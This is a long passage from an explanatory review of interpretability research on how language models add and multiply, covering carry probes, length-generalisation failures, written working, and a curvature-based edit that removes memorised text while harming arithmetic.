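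Wen and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen3-4B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that reads each digit separately. They gave it 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers, stopped it at its first mistake, and recorded its state in the last layer at each digit. Then they trained probes at the fifth digit of the answer:

| What the probe predicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The digit the model writes | 98.8% |
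| Last digit of the column sum | 98.6% |
| Carry into the column | 96.8% |
| The correct digit | 94.9% |
| Whether the model is right | 82.4% |

The states form ten clusters, one for each digit the model is about to write. Within each cluster, they are sorted by the incoming carry, so a 3 made from 3 and no carry is in a different place from a 3 made from 2 and a carry of 1. In the small multiplication network of Satariyan and colleagues, a ring of states was also ordered by the carry. Most of Qwen's mistakes in sums were off by one, and their states lay between two clusters.

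As the noise account predicts, the error rate rose sharply when $\Phi$ was near 1 or 2 and was lowest around the halfway points, such as 1.5. A curve based on normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05 explained 80% of the variation in the error rate. At that noise level, a sum with a potential of 1.02 would go wrong about a third of the time, and one with a potential of 0.90 about 2% of the time. The fitted noise grew to 0.12 for four numbers and 0.25 for five, so the model's accuracy should decline with more numbers here too.

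A further test used probes to read the column sum and the carry from the model's state, then computed each digit from the two. This gave the right digit 86.7% of the time. Using the true carry instead of the probe's raised accuracy to 96.0%, while using the true column sum instead raised it only to 90.5%. The model therefore seems to add the digits in a column fairly reliably and to handle the carry less reliably.

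It is less clear that Qwen uses the carry potential itself. Wen and colleagues pushed the model's state along the line from the cluster for "write 4, carry 1" to the cluster for "write 5, carry 2", and the output changed from 4 to 5. States near the boundary needed a smaller push than states well inside a cluster. But the two clusters differ in the digit as well as the carry, so a push in that direction should favour 5 however the model calculates the digit. Wen and colleagues also made the change in the last layer, after most of the calculation, and illustrated it with only four sums. The pattern of mistakes is stronger evidence. They acknowledge that they didn't find the parts of the network that do the addition.

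### Kripke's problem and the length-shift test

All these models learned from a finite number of sums, and addition covers infinitely many. The philosopher Saul Kripke described the general problem in his 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. In his example, someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 is asked for 68+57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" they have always meant another function, "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All the person's past answers fit both functions equally well. The sceptic accepts that 68+57 is 125 but asks what fact about the person's past makes 125, rather than 5, the answer they should give.

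Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply this to language models in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*. They argue that because a model's training text is a finite history of use, good results on new sums don't by themselves establish that the model has learned addition. One could reply that training gives the model a disposition to add, which also covers sums it has never seen. They answer that the sceptic can ask what makes it a disposition to add rather than to "quadd".

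They also fine-tuned several small language models on 50,000 sums of numbers with up to $n$ digits, then tested them on slightly longer numbers. The extra digits make the problem larger but don't change the rule for adding.

| Model | $n$ | Up to $n$ digits | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15 | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
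| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |

If Llama 3.2 1B made independent mistakes at the same rate per column on 16-digit sums as on 15-digit sums, its accuracy would barely change, so such mistakes can't explain the sharp drop. Whatever the model learned worked only for the lengths it was trained on.

Probing Llama 3.2 1B gave a hint of why it fails on longer sums. Just before the model began its answer, a probe could read the last digit of the first number from its internal state 87.0% of the time and the last digit of the second number 98.1% of the time. It could read the last digit of the sum only 12.7% of the time, when guessing would give 10%. Barman and colleagues then trained the model with extra signals about the numbers, which raised that figure to 84.8%, but accuracy still collapsed on longer sums. They conclude that having the right information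 inside the model isn't enough for it to handle sums of any length.

But the 12.7% may only mean that the model hasn't worked out the last digit of the sum yet. At that point it is about to start writing its answer, and it won't need the last digit until several tokens later. It also gets most sums of practised lengths right, so it must usually work out that digit in time. Baeumel and colleagues found much the same with probes in Mistral and Gemma, which barely represented the units digit while writing the hundreds.

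The test also measures two abilities at once, representing longer numbers and applying the rule to them, as Barman and colleagues acknowledge. In one experiment they gave Qwen3-0.6B extra information about each digit's place in its number, a technique called Abacus. This shows how the columns line up but not how to carry. The model's accuracy rose from 0% to 72.9% on numbers one or two digits longer and to 34.2% on numbers three or four digits longer. Much of the collapse therefore came from losing track of the columns, which also caused most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes.

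We learn more about these models from the length-shift test than from Kripke's argument. His sceptic would raise the same doubt about a person who adds numbers of any length correctly, so no test of this kind could answer him. The test checks only whether a model keeps adding as we do when the numbers get longer, and these models do not.

### When the model writes out its working

A model can avoid some of these problems by writing down each column and its carry. In 147+255, once it has written that 7+5 is 12, it only has to add 4, 5 and the carried 1 for the next column, which a small table or a few partial rules can handle. The written steps together follow column addition, but no single pass performs it. Correct steps therefore don't show how the model adds 147 and 255 when it answers straight away, or even how it found that 7+5 is 12.

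Even when a model writes out its steps, its final answer may not come from them. Barman and colleagues gave models a rule for adding two numbers from right to left and asked them to write out every intermediate state and then the sum. On five-digit numbers, Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right, but only 24 of those came with a correct sequence of states. In the other 66, it must have reached the right answer in some other way or recovered from its mistakes. With 35 digits, it got only 39 of 100 sums right, even though it had been given the rule.

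*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) examines how written working changes during post-training, the phase in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. Dalton used Olmo 3 7B because its developers published a copy from each stage. The first copy had learned from example answers, the second had also learned from preferences between answers, and the final one had also practised on problems with checkable solutions. Dalton gave each copy sums of two-, four- and six-digit numbers, once asking for only the answer and once asking for step-by-step reasoning.

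On problems where both prompts led to a finished response, writing out the working raised the final copy's accuracy from 86.9% to 93.1%. The first copy gained 5.0 percentage points and the second lost 2.6. Only the final copy's gain was statistically significant, and that gain wasn't significantly larger than the first copy's. The comparison leaves out many hard problems, because the final copy often failed to finish its working on six-digit sums. Over both prompts, the final copy's accuracy was close to 100% on two-digit sums and 72.8% on six-digit sums.

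These gains are unlikely to come from remembered sums. Dalton searched the public post-training data for the test problems and found 76 of the 98 two-digit sums, but only one four-digit sum, 9999+1, and no six-digit sums. The search didn't cover the text from the earlier phase of training, so the model may have seen the sums there.

To test whether the quality of the working mattered, Dalton gave each copy the working written by another copy and asked for the final answer. All three did best with the final copy's working. This suggests that post-training improved the model's working more than its ability to use it. Dalton couldn't tell whether each copy calculated from the working it was given, checked it or just read off the answer.

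Dalton tested whether the model relied on the carries it had written. Stopping the model from attending to a sentence that used a carry disrupted the rest of the answer no more than blocking a random sentence did. Blocking the previous sentence too, where the model had worked out the carry, disrupted the final copy significantly more than blocking a random pair did. The model can apparently recover a carry from nearby text if one mention is missing. Blocking both sentences also disturbed other digits, so the effect isn't due to the carry alone.

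Probes could read the carry from the model's states about equally well in the first and final copies, but Dalton's attempts to change it mostly failed. Dalton swapped states between pairs of problems with opposite carries, chosen so that only one answer digit should change. A method that learns which part of the state to swap produced the expected answer in 1 of 64 cases for the first copy and 8 of 64 for the final one. Replacing the whole state at the eight tokens before the column failed in all 64 attempts. In the small multiplication networks, a similar swap changed the thousands digit as expected in most cases. The carry in Olmo may be spread over more of the network than Dalton changed, or the model may have read it again from the working it had already written.

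## An edit that removes memorised text also harms arithmetic

Probing and patching examine a model's activity on particular sums. Researchers can also change the weights, which are the same for every input, and see which abilities suffer. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) at Goodfire did this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, removing the parts of the weights that seemed to be used for memorised text. The edited model could no longer recite most of the passages it had known word for word. It still did well on logic tests but was much worse at arithmetic.

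### Why memorised text looks flat on average

The loss is the penalty that training reduces, and it is high when the model gives the actual next token a low probability. Researchers call a combined change to many weights, in fixed proportions, a direction. Near the end of training, a nudge of size $\delta$ along a direction changes the loss roughly like this:

$$L(\delta) \approx L(0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,c\,\delta^2$$

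The number $c$ is the curvature. When $c$ is large, the loss rises steeply on both sides, so a small nudge increases it a lot. When $c$ is close to zero, the loss is nearly flat and the same nudge barely changes it.

The loss curvature tends to be high for a single memorised example, because a small change to the right weights disrupts its recall. Garg, Ravikumar and Roy therefore proposed measuring how much a network has memorised a training image by the curvature around it, in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*.

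Merullo and colleagues instead averaged the curvature over a large amount of text, which reverses the pattern. For example, a direction that matters for only one memorised passage among 10,000 texts might have a curvature of 1,000 on that passage and zero on the rest, for an average of 0.1. A direction that the model uses for every text, with a curvature of 2 each time, averages 2. The first direction is 500 times as sharp as the second on the memorised passage, but the second is 20 times as sharp on average.

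### Cutting out the flat directions

Calculating every curvature in a large model is impossible in practice, since the number of values grows with the square of the number of weights. Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC, which works on one weight matrix at a time. Their edit has four steps:

1. Run the model on about 20 million tokens of training text. At each matrix, record the inputs and the gradients, which measure how much the loss would change if each output changed.
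2. Find the main patterns $v_j$ in the inputs and $u_i$ in the gradients, along with their strengths $\mu_j$ and $\lambda_i$.
3. Rewrite the matrix as a sum of components, each of which responds to one input pattern and produces one output pattern:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^{\top}$$

4. Rank the components by their estimated curvature, $\lambda_i\mu_j$. Keep the highest-ranking ones until they account for a chosen share of the total, and set the rest to zero.

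The product $\lambda_i\mu_j$ is large only if the input pattern is common or strong and the output pattern also matters to the loss.

The main model was the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2, whose training text is public. The researchers edited the feed-forward blocks in layers 23 to 25 of its 32 layers and kept 60% of the total curvature. They changed only the two sets of input weights, so the edit altered what the neurons respond to but not what they write. Ranking the components doesn't require a list of memorised passages, but the researchers used such passages to choose the layers and the 60%.

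They tested recall on training passages that the model could continue exactly for 48 tokens, and on 512 historical quotations whose last eight tokens it could supply. For comparison they used BalancedSubnet, an existing method that takes a list of passages to forget and learns which weights to switch off. The table also gives perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

| | Original | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
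|---|---|---|---|
| Training passages recited exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% | 6.0% |
| Quotations completed exactly | 99.9% | 16.1% | 60.0% |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 19.04 | 22.84 | 23.59 |

BalancedSubnet left most of the quotations intact because they were not on its list. The curvature edit removed most of them without targeting them specifically. In a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2, it cut exact recall to 2.8% for training passages and 27.7% for quotations.

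One memorised passage was a list of numbers rising by ten. The original model continued it with 008, 018, 028 and 038, while the edited model wrote 008, 019, 029 and 039. Its numbers after 008 still rose by ten, but each was one too high.

A test on image classifiers gives clearer evidence that the flat directions hold memorised material. The researchers gave 10% of the training images random labels, which a network can learn only by memorising them. After the edit, the network reproduced 3.5% of the wrong labels, down from 81.6%. It gave 66.5% of those images their true labels, up from 10.5%, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

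### What the edited model could still do

Merullo and colleagues then ran the edited OLMo 2 7B on standard tests and compared its scores with the original model's. It kept 95–106% of its performance on logical reasoning and 93–99% on questions that came with a source text. It kept 74–86% on factual questions without a source and 66–74% on mathematics. Some individual scores, in percent:

| Test | Original | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
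|---|---|---|---|
| True/false logic expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
| Putting five objects in order from clues | 40.4 | 40.4 | 38.0 |
| TriviaQA, with source text | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| TriviaQA, without source text | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| PopQA, facts without source text | 80.7 | 59.8 | 77.9 |
| GSM8K, school word problems | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| MMLU-Pro, mathematics questions | 23.4 | 15.8 | 22.6 |
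| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |

The multi-step arithmetic score fell the most of these, to 40% of its original value, well below the 66–74% range the researchers give for mathematics.

TriviaQA shows the effect on facts most directly, because its two versions have similar questions and differ only in whether the source text is provided. When given the text, the edited model did nearly as well as before, so it had lost some of the answers but mostly kept the ability to find them. Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It barely changed for the largest city of a country, but fell by 78% relative to the original for the chief executives of companies.

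Some of the stability in reasoning scores is weak evidence that the edit spares reasoning. On the task of tracking three shuffled objects, the original model scored 34.8%, close to the 33% expected from guessing among three answers, so the edit had little room to lower the score. But the original model scored well above chance on the two logic tasks in the table, and the edited model did at least as well on them.

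### The calculation or the reasoning around it

A model can get a word problem wrong through faulty reasoning or faulty arithmetic, so Merullo and colleagues looked at what the models wrote. In one GSM8K problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The original and edited models used exactly the same words to work out 80 and 160. The original then correctly added 20+80+160 to get 260, but the edited model got 220.

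This is a single example, and the researchers say that not every pair of answers was so alike. They didn't count how often the calculation was at fault. The test scores are better evidence for their interpretation than the sheep example. In a suite of 27 mostly reasoning tasks, the edited model lost more than five points on only three: multi-step arithmetic, counting objects and deciding whether a list of steps leads back to the starting point. All three involve working with numbers. Its score on university-level computer science questions stayed at 26%, while its score on mathematics questions from the same test fell by a third.

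The researchers also give an example of improvement, where only the edited model finds that "False or not (True) and False" is false. But it reaches this answer through two mistakes. It evaluates "False or not (True)" as true, as the original model does, and then joins the parts with "and" where the original uses "or". The example therefore isn't evidence of better logic.

### From recitation to reasoning

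Merullo and colleagues place abilities on a range from word-for-word recitation to logical reasoning, with factual recall and arithmetic in between. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an explanation for general readers, suggests that the rule the model uses for a sum like 30+60 relies on parts of the model that are also used for memorised text. It compares this to how people rely on memorised multiplication tables.

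The order of the scores alone can't establish such a range, because any edit that harms some tasks more than others produces an order, whatever the reason for the harm. The researchers therefore also measured how strongly different inputs activate the components. At the feed-forward block in layer 22, the flattest half of the components was 23.1% more active on memorised passages than on ordinary text, and the sharpest tenth was 26% more active on ordinary text. In the edited layers, two-digit addition and subtraction tended to activate the flat half more, as memorised passages did, while questions with a source text showed the opposite pattern. The activity roughly predicted which abilities the edit would harm.

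This is good evidence that arithmetic depends on flat components, but weaker evidence that arithmetic and recitation share them. Half of all components is a large group, so sums could use one set of flat components and memorised passages another, and both measurements would look the same.

The researchers leave the explanation open. They write that the model may have memorised the problems or may need narrowly used directions to calculate precisely. They also mention that a flat direction could be part of a sophisticated structure like the helix in GPT-J.

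### Rarely used, or easily damaged?

A direction can be flat on average because the model rarely needs it, even if it is part of a general skill. If five of the 10,000 imagined texts contain sums, an adding mechanism with a curvature of 100 on those five and 0 on the rest would average 0.05, which is even flatter than the direction for the memorised passage. The edit would remove the adding mechanism first, even though that mechanism might work for sums the model had never seen. The 28 addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B are a plausible example. The model also uses them for questions about dates and times, so they can't be a list of stored sums.

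Models can also learn skills that are rare in their training text. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, added new tasks to the training text of OLMo models at controlled frequencies, and only the larger models learned the rare, complex ones. In a simplified version that they could analyse mathematically, a network gives priority to features according to

$$u = \pi\lambda$$

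where $\pi$ is how often the task occurs and $\lambda$ is how much the feature contributes to it. Average curvature combines frequency and importance in a similar way. An edit based on it should therefore tend to remove rare skills along with rare passages.

One could test this by measuring curvature on text full of different sums. Directions that serve addition in general would then become sharp, while a direction for one stored answer would stay flat. A follow-up on much smaller networks shows that the choice of data matters. In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers with 10% wrong labels and calculated each layer's curvature exactly instead of using K-FAC. When they measured curvature on correctly labelled images, keeping only the sharpest directions in one late layer separated the memorised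 labels from the real task. The separation was weaker when the sample included the wrong labels. They also analysed a simple linear model in which useful but weak features become mixed with memorised noise, so removing the flat directions discards both.

The other rival explanation is that arithmetic tolerates less damage than other abilities. A sum has to be exactly right, so a small loss of precision can turn 260 into 220. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that removing whole layers, which doesn't target memorised text, reduced accuracy on basic arithmetic to 29% on average, and further training didn't fully restore it. The position of the edit may matter too. In Llama 3 8B, the feed-forward blocks from layer 16 onwards work out the answer to a sum. If OLMo 2 is similar, changing its feed-forward blocks in layers 23 to 25 would harm arithmetic whichever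 components the researchers removed.

Some abilities may generally fail before others. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (2026) found that, on tasks with short answers, abilities failed in almost the same order under four kinds of random damage, with a median correlation of 0.90. Within each model, the order was also similar under pruning (removing weights) and quantization (storing them less precisely). But the order may differ between models. *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (2026) found that mild pruning harmed question answering least in the Qwen3 models and most in the Gemma 3 models.

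The comparison with BalancedSubnet suggests that fragility isn't the whole explanation. BalancedSubnet raised perplexity slightly more than the curvature edit did, yet it lowered the GSM8K score by only 6.5 points, compared with 22.8, and multi-step arithmetic by 2 points, compared with 17.6. It did more harm elsewhere, such as reducing accuracy on sorting words from 13.6% to 0.4%. Arithmetic is therefore not always the ability that suffers most when an edit damages OLMo 2. BalancedSubnet is an imperfect control because it changes individual weights instead of whole components. Removing randomly chosen components from the same three layers would be a closer control.

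## What the cases share, where they differ, and whether "memorised or computed" survives

Researchers studied these cases with different methods and problems, so the table compares what they established and doesn't rank the models. Causal evidence here means results from experiments that changed something inside the model and recorded the effect on its answers.

| Case | What the model stores | How the pieces combine | How far correct answers extend | Typical errors | Causal evidence |
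|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | unknown | unknown | all two-digit sums, a tenth of five-digit sums | some missed carries | none |
| Llama 3 8B | partial rules in about 3,200 neurons per operation | each rule raises the scores of numbers that fit it | 97% of additions and 84% of multiplications, numbers up to 300 | too little support for the right answer | strong that the neurons matter, weaker that they act independently |
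| Claude 3.5 Haiku | last digits for digit pairs, rough sizes | a rough sum and a last digit meet near the output | all two-digit sums | none on two-digit sums | strong, but for a few prompts |
| GPT-J | numbers as points on a helix | two helices become the helix of the sum | 80.5% of two-digit sums | ten too low or too high | strong for the helix, none for the rotation |
| Small multiplication networks | codes for digits | column totals with a carry | four-digit numbers, the only length tested | middle digits wrong, often by one | strong for the carry or the column total |
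| Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 and Qwen3-4B on longer sums | unclear | a column sum plus an estimated carry | accuracy falls as sums get more numbers | wrong carries in borderline columns | moderate |
| OLMo 2 7B after the curvature edit | weight components that most text hardly uses | nobody has traced it | word-problem score fell from 67.5% to 44.7% | 220 instead of 260 | strong that arithmetic needs the components, weak on why |

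### What recurs and what doesn't

Where researchers could trace how a model reached an answer, they found partial results and no stored answer to the whole problem. Llama's neurons narrow the answer to a range, a remainder or a digit. Haiku uses a rough sum and a last digit, and the multiplication networks use digit pairs and column totals.

Several of the models also handle an answer's rough size separately from its exact ending. This split is clearest in Haiku, but GPT-2 XL uses long waves for size and short ones for the ending, Llama has range rules and remainder rules, and GPT-J has a slow dial and several fast ones. The split is much less useful in multiplication, because it doesn't determine the middle digits of a long product.

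The models usually combine their partial results late. Almost no feature in Haiku represents the complete answer before the last layers, and in GPT-J the last nine layers turn the helix for the sum into scores for particular numbers. Llama is a partial exception, because a probe could read the answer from about halfway through the network. Combining results late is weak evidence for heuristics. Every transformer adds up its layers' contributions before it scores the next token, so any method made of several parts would look like this.

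An explicit carry is far from universal. The clearest examples come from small networks that read digits separately and whose training required carrying. Haiku uses the rough size of the sum to choose between 85 and 95, and a dial for the last digit involves no carry. Qwen3-4B may be an intermediate case, since its estimate of the carry can be close to 1 without reaching it.

The models also don't share one scheme of rotation. Small networks that learned modular addition used the Clock method, the Pizza method or no circles. The helix fits GPT-J better than Llama 3.1 8B, and Haiku has features for leading digits that don't fit any circular representation. Some of this variety may come from the research methods, since nobody has applied all of them to the same model and sums.

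### The exclusion argument, step by step

Brown and colleagues reasoned that GPT-3 must be calculating answers rather than recalling them, because it correctly answers sums it has never seen. The same reasoning applies to any model that does this. One can easily go further and conclude that such a model knows how to add.

Whether recalling and calculating are the only options depends on what "calculating" means. If it means any method other than looking up a finished answer, they are the only options, but the conclusion is then only that the model has no table of finished answers. If it means running a procedure that gives the right answer to every sum, partial rules are a third option, and the conclusion doesn't follow. The argument seems stronger than it is because we accept the premise in the first sense and read the conclusion in the second. Nikankin and colleagues began with a similar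 choice, between reusable algorithms and memorised training data, and their evidence led them to a third answer.

The premise also assumes that a model has one method. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that a single model can contain a hierarchy of mechanisms, from word-for-word recall and statistics about word sequences up to compact general circuits. They recommend asking which mechanism handles a particular task. A model could recall 2+2, combine partial rules for 36+59 and write out the columns for a ten-digit sum. Psychologists found a similar mixture in adults, who seem to recall most simple sums and work out others. A score such as GPT-3's 80.2% on three-digit additions is an average over all the methods the model uses.

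A model that has stored no answers might still have stored parts of answers. Suppose we train a small network on 1,000 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, chosen at random, and test it on the other 9,000. It has seen none of the test sums, so it can't have stored their answers. But there are only 100 pairs of last digits, and each appears about ten times in the training sums. The chance that even one pair is missing is about 1 in 400. The network could have memorised the last digit of the answer for every pair, and the test wouldn't detect it.

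A better test would leave out of the training data every sum in which one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. A network with a separate entry for each pair of last digits should then get the last digit of 36+59 wrong, while a network that rotates dials could still get it right, because it can learn the positions of 6 and 9 from other sums. Researchers can run this test only when they control the training data, which rules out most large language models.

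A model that calculates in some reasonable sense needn't calculate as people do. Haiku's explanation of 36+59 included carrying a 1, but its attribution graph contained no such step. Levesque was willing to call even a strange method addition, provided it worked for any list of numbers.

Language models have the most trouble with that proviso. Barman and colleagues suggest a way to tell whether a model has learned a rule or a habit that works only within the practised range. A model that had learned the rule might get gradually worse as longer numbers strained its memory or precision, but its accuracy shouldn't collapse just beyond the lengths in its training. The accuracy of the models they fine-tuned did collapse. None of the six remedies they tried from earlier research removed the collapse, though many extended the range of correct answers, some considerably.

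### The mirror argument: memorisation inferred from failure

Some sceptics argue in the other direction. When a model does well on ordinary problems but badly on altered ones that call for the same method, they conclude that it memorised the ordinary answers, since the alteration wouldn't have mattered if it had been calculating. Like the exclusion argument, this one has a gap because it assumes that a model either recalls or calculates.

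Addition in base 11, where 36+59 is 94, shows why it is hard to tell stored answers from computed ones. A model that added the way Haiku does, but kept using its base-10 components, would get about 92 from its rough path and 5 from its last-digit path, so it would answer 95. This would look like a stored answer, even though the model has no entry for 36+59. A pupil who adds by columns could make the same mistake, because her memorised table of single-digit sums is also in base 10. The error shows that some part of the method is tied to base 10, but that part could be a whole stored answer, a partial rule or one step of an algorithm.

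A dispute about analogies raised a similar question. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe puzzles in which ABC becomes ABE and the solver has to change MNO in the same way, giving MNQ. Large language models matched or beat the average person on such puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell found that the models did worse when the alphabet was shuffled, and took this as a sign that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which models do badly without running code. People also have to count, but they can look back at the printed alphabet.

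Millière and Rathkopf call the habit of reading every failure as missing ability "auxiliary oversight". They list three kinds of outside cause, and arithmetic has examples of each:

- A test can demand an extra skill. GPT-3.5 got more long additions right when commas grouped the digits from the right, though the sums were the same.
- A model can have too little room to compute. One pass through the network allows a fixed number of steps, and writing out the working allows more.
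- Another mechanism can interfere. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the rotation was already developing while memorised answers still kept accuracy on new sums low.

The third kind is a particular problem for the mirror argument, since a network can contain a general method and still fail because of what it has memorised. Its failure would then be evidence of memorisation but not against calculation.

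Comparisons between models and people may also be unfair. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) notes that, in work on grammar, researchers tend to treat people's mistakes as slips and models' mistakes as missing knowledge. It connects this to what the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation", judging nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of what people can do. In arithmetic, adults also make mistakes when they add long numbers, and nobody concludes that they can't add.

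But if every failure could count as a slip, no result could be evidence that a model lacks an ability. Millière and Rathkopf therefore look at the cause of the failure, which they count as outside the ability if it lies in parts of the system that play no role when the model succeeds. By this standard, the badly grouped digits in GPT-3.5 are probably an outside cause. Llama's multiplication errors probably come from within the ability, if Nikankin and colleagues are right that the same neurons that produce correct answers sometimes support them too weakly. Their evidence for this was weak, so the classification is tentative, but researchers can investigate it.

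### Can "memorised or computed" be rescued?

Answering "memorised" would keep the question, but it would make the word too broad to distinguish anything. Nikankin and colleagues describe Llama's neurons as memorised rules, and the model evidently did store them. But a pupil who adds by columns has also memorised the sums of single digits and the order of the steps, and if storing rules counts as memorising, so does almost every learned skill. The exclusion argument was about finished answers, which don't help with a new sum, whereas Llama's rules also apply to sums it has never seen.

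The defence is right that the amount of stored material matters. Beckmann and Queloz reserve the top level of their scheme, "principled understanding", for models that stop relying on memorised facts and find a compact circuit connecting them. They point to grokking, in which networks usually become simpler inside as they begin to solve new problems. Llama's addition doesn't look especially compact. A full table of sums for numbers from 0 to 300 would have 90,601 entries. Llama uses about 3,200 neurons, but each has thousands of weights. The comparison is rough because those weights may serve other purposes, but it isn't obvious that the rules take up less room than the table.

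One could also defend "computed" because the neurons together turn two numbers into an answer in the same fixed way every time. That makes the whole collection an algorithm in the loosest sense, but looking up an entry in a table is one too. If an algorithm has to be right for every problem of a kind, Llama's multiplication doesn't qualify. Haiku's addition does for sums of two numbers below 100, since it got all 10,000 of them right. An idealised version of its method, with sharp bands for size and a table of digit pairs, would be a genuine algorithm for that range. Unlike column addition, though, it would need new bands for larger numbers.

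There is a mathematical reason why this defence can't be dismissed outright, and Sasaki and colleagues supply the example in their study of how models compare quantities. They define a heuristic as a rule that gives the wrong answer for at least one pair of quantities. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two numerals and $s_1$ and $s_2$ the sizes of their units, then the first quantity is larger whenever

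$$(\log r_1-\log r_2)+(\log s_1-\log s_2)>0$$

One way to compare 110 cm with 1.2 m is to add the differences between the base-10 logarithms of their numerals and of their units. The numerals differ by 1.96 in favour of 110 cm, and the units differ by 2 in favour of 1.2 m. The total is 0.04 in favour of 1.2 m, so 1.2 m is longer. Each difference on its own is a heuristic that gets many pairs wrong, but adding them with equal weight gives the exact rule.

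The result changes if a model keeps only the direction of each difference. The total is then 1−1=0 for 110 cm against 1.2 m, and it is also 0 for 190 cm against 1.2 m, where the answer is the opposite. Sasaki and colleagues checked which version better predicts the preferences of Qwen3-4B, by fitting simple weighted sums to its outputs on metric lengths:

| Predictor | Variation explained, all pairs | Variation explained, close pairs |
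|---|---|---|
| Exact difference between the quantities | 69.0% | 2.2% |
| Numeral and unit differences, full values | 71.2% | 6.3% |
| Numeral and unit differences, direction only | 81.7% | 76.3% |

For close comparisons, the exact difference explains almost none of the model's behaviour, while the two crude cues explain most of it. Qwen therefore appears to use the cues too coarsely for them to combine into the correct rule. So whether a set of partial rules amounts to an algorithm depends on how precisely the model represents each rule and how it weights them. Researchers can measure both, but calling the rules "heuristics" doesn't specify either.

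The most moderate defence of the distinction treats memorising and computing as two ends of a scale. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that Llama's mechanism is "somewhere in the middle", and Merullo and colleagues place arithmetic on a continuum between recitation and reasoning. A scale describes the cases better than a choice between two categories. Merullo and colleagues also argue that a sum can test whether a model produces something new even if the model has memorised the rules it uses, an argument that fits partial rules well.

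But a scale needs a single quantity to order things by. One candidate is how many problems each stored piece covers. An entry in a full table covers one sum, Haiku's feature for 6 plus 9 covers 100, and a rule for the carry covers every column of every sum. This order doesn't match the models' accuracy, though. GPT-J's dials apply to every number below 100, yet it gets a fifth of two-digit sums wrong, while Haiku's narrower digit pairs are part of a method that gets them all right. Average curvature, which Merullo and colleagues used, can be low both for narrow patterns and for general machinery that is rarely needed. Two models could therefore sit at the same point on the scale and add in quite different ways.

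### Four questions instead of one

The cases are easier to compare if we ask about their properties separately. What does the model store? Does it combine the stored parts to answer a new problem? How far do its correct answers extend? And does it use the same procedure for every problem in that range? For 36+59, the answers for a full table, for column addition and for Claude 3.5 Haiku are:

| Question | Full table | Column addition | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
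|---|---|---|---|
| What does it store? | 95, under 36 and 59 | sums of single digits and the steps | last digits for digit pairs, and rules about rough size |
| Does it combine parts? | no | yes, column by column | yes, in parallel paths that meet late |
| How far does it extend? | the sums in the table | numbers of any length | at least all sums of two numbers below 100 |
| Is the procedure uniform? | yes | yes | apparently for most two-digit sums |

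"Memorised" and "computed" each cover several of these answers at once. Calling a system a memoriser means that it stores finished answers, combines nothing and can't go beyond its examples. A calculator is usually taken to store little, combine parts by one procedure and work at any length. Haiku relies on stored material, as a memoriser does, but also combines it, as a calculator does, so neither word fits.

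The evidence for these answers varies in quality. We know what Haiku stores and combines for 36+59 from the attribution graph and from experiments that suppressed single features. Replacing the feature for 6 plus 9 with the one for 9 plus 9 changed a predicted year from 1995 to 1998, which is good evidence that the stored digit pairs are interchangeable parts. The evidence that Haiku adds all sums the same way is weaker. Ameisen and colleagues found sensible connections among the features across many sums, but a graph for 36+59 can't show whether the model takes a shortcut for 50+50. The test of all two-digit sums doesn't show how Haiku handles longer ones. Tests of a later and larger Claude model found many wrong carries in long sums, but that model may add differently.

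Llama 3 and GPT-J differ mainly in what they store. Llama 3 stores rules that respond to ranges, remainders and digit patterns, while GPT-J stores positions on a helix. Both combine these pieces to answer new sums, and both are less reliable than Haiku. Whether GPT-J's procedure is uniform depends on how it carries out the rotation, which is still unknown.

The questions are useful even when nobody can look inside a model, and testing them doesn't require deciding whether it "really" calculates. Held-out digit pairs would test what a model stores, and longer numbers test how far its method extends. If the errors cluster on particular kinds of sum, as they do around columns that add up to 9 or 10, the model probably isn't using the method pupils learn at school.

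### How much can internal evidence settle?

Looking inside a model gives positive evidence for a particular mechanism, which is an advantage over ruling out one explanation and accepting whatever is left. But that evidence seldom singles out one mechanism.

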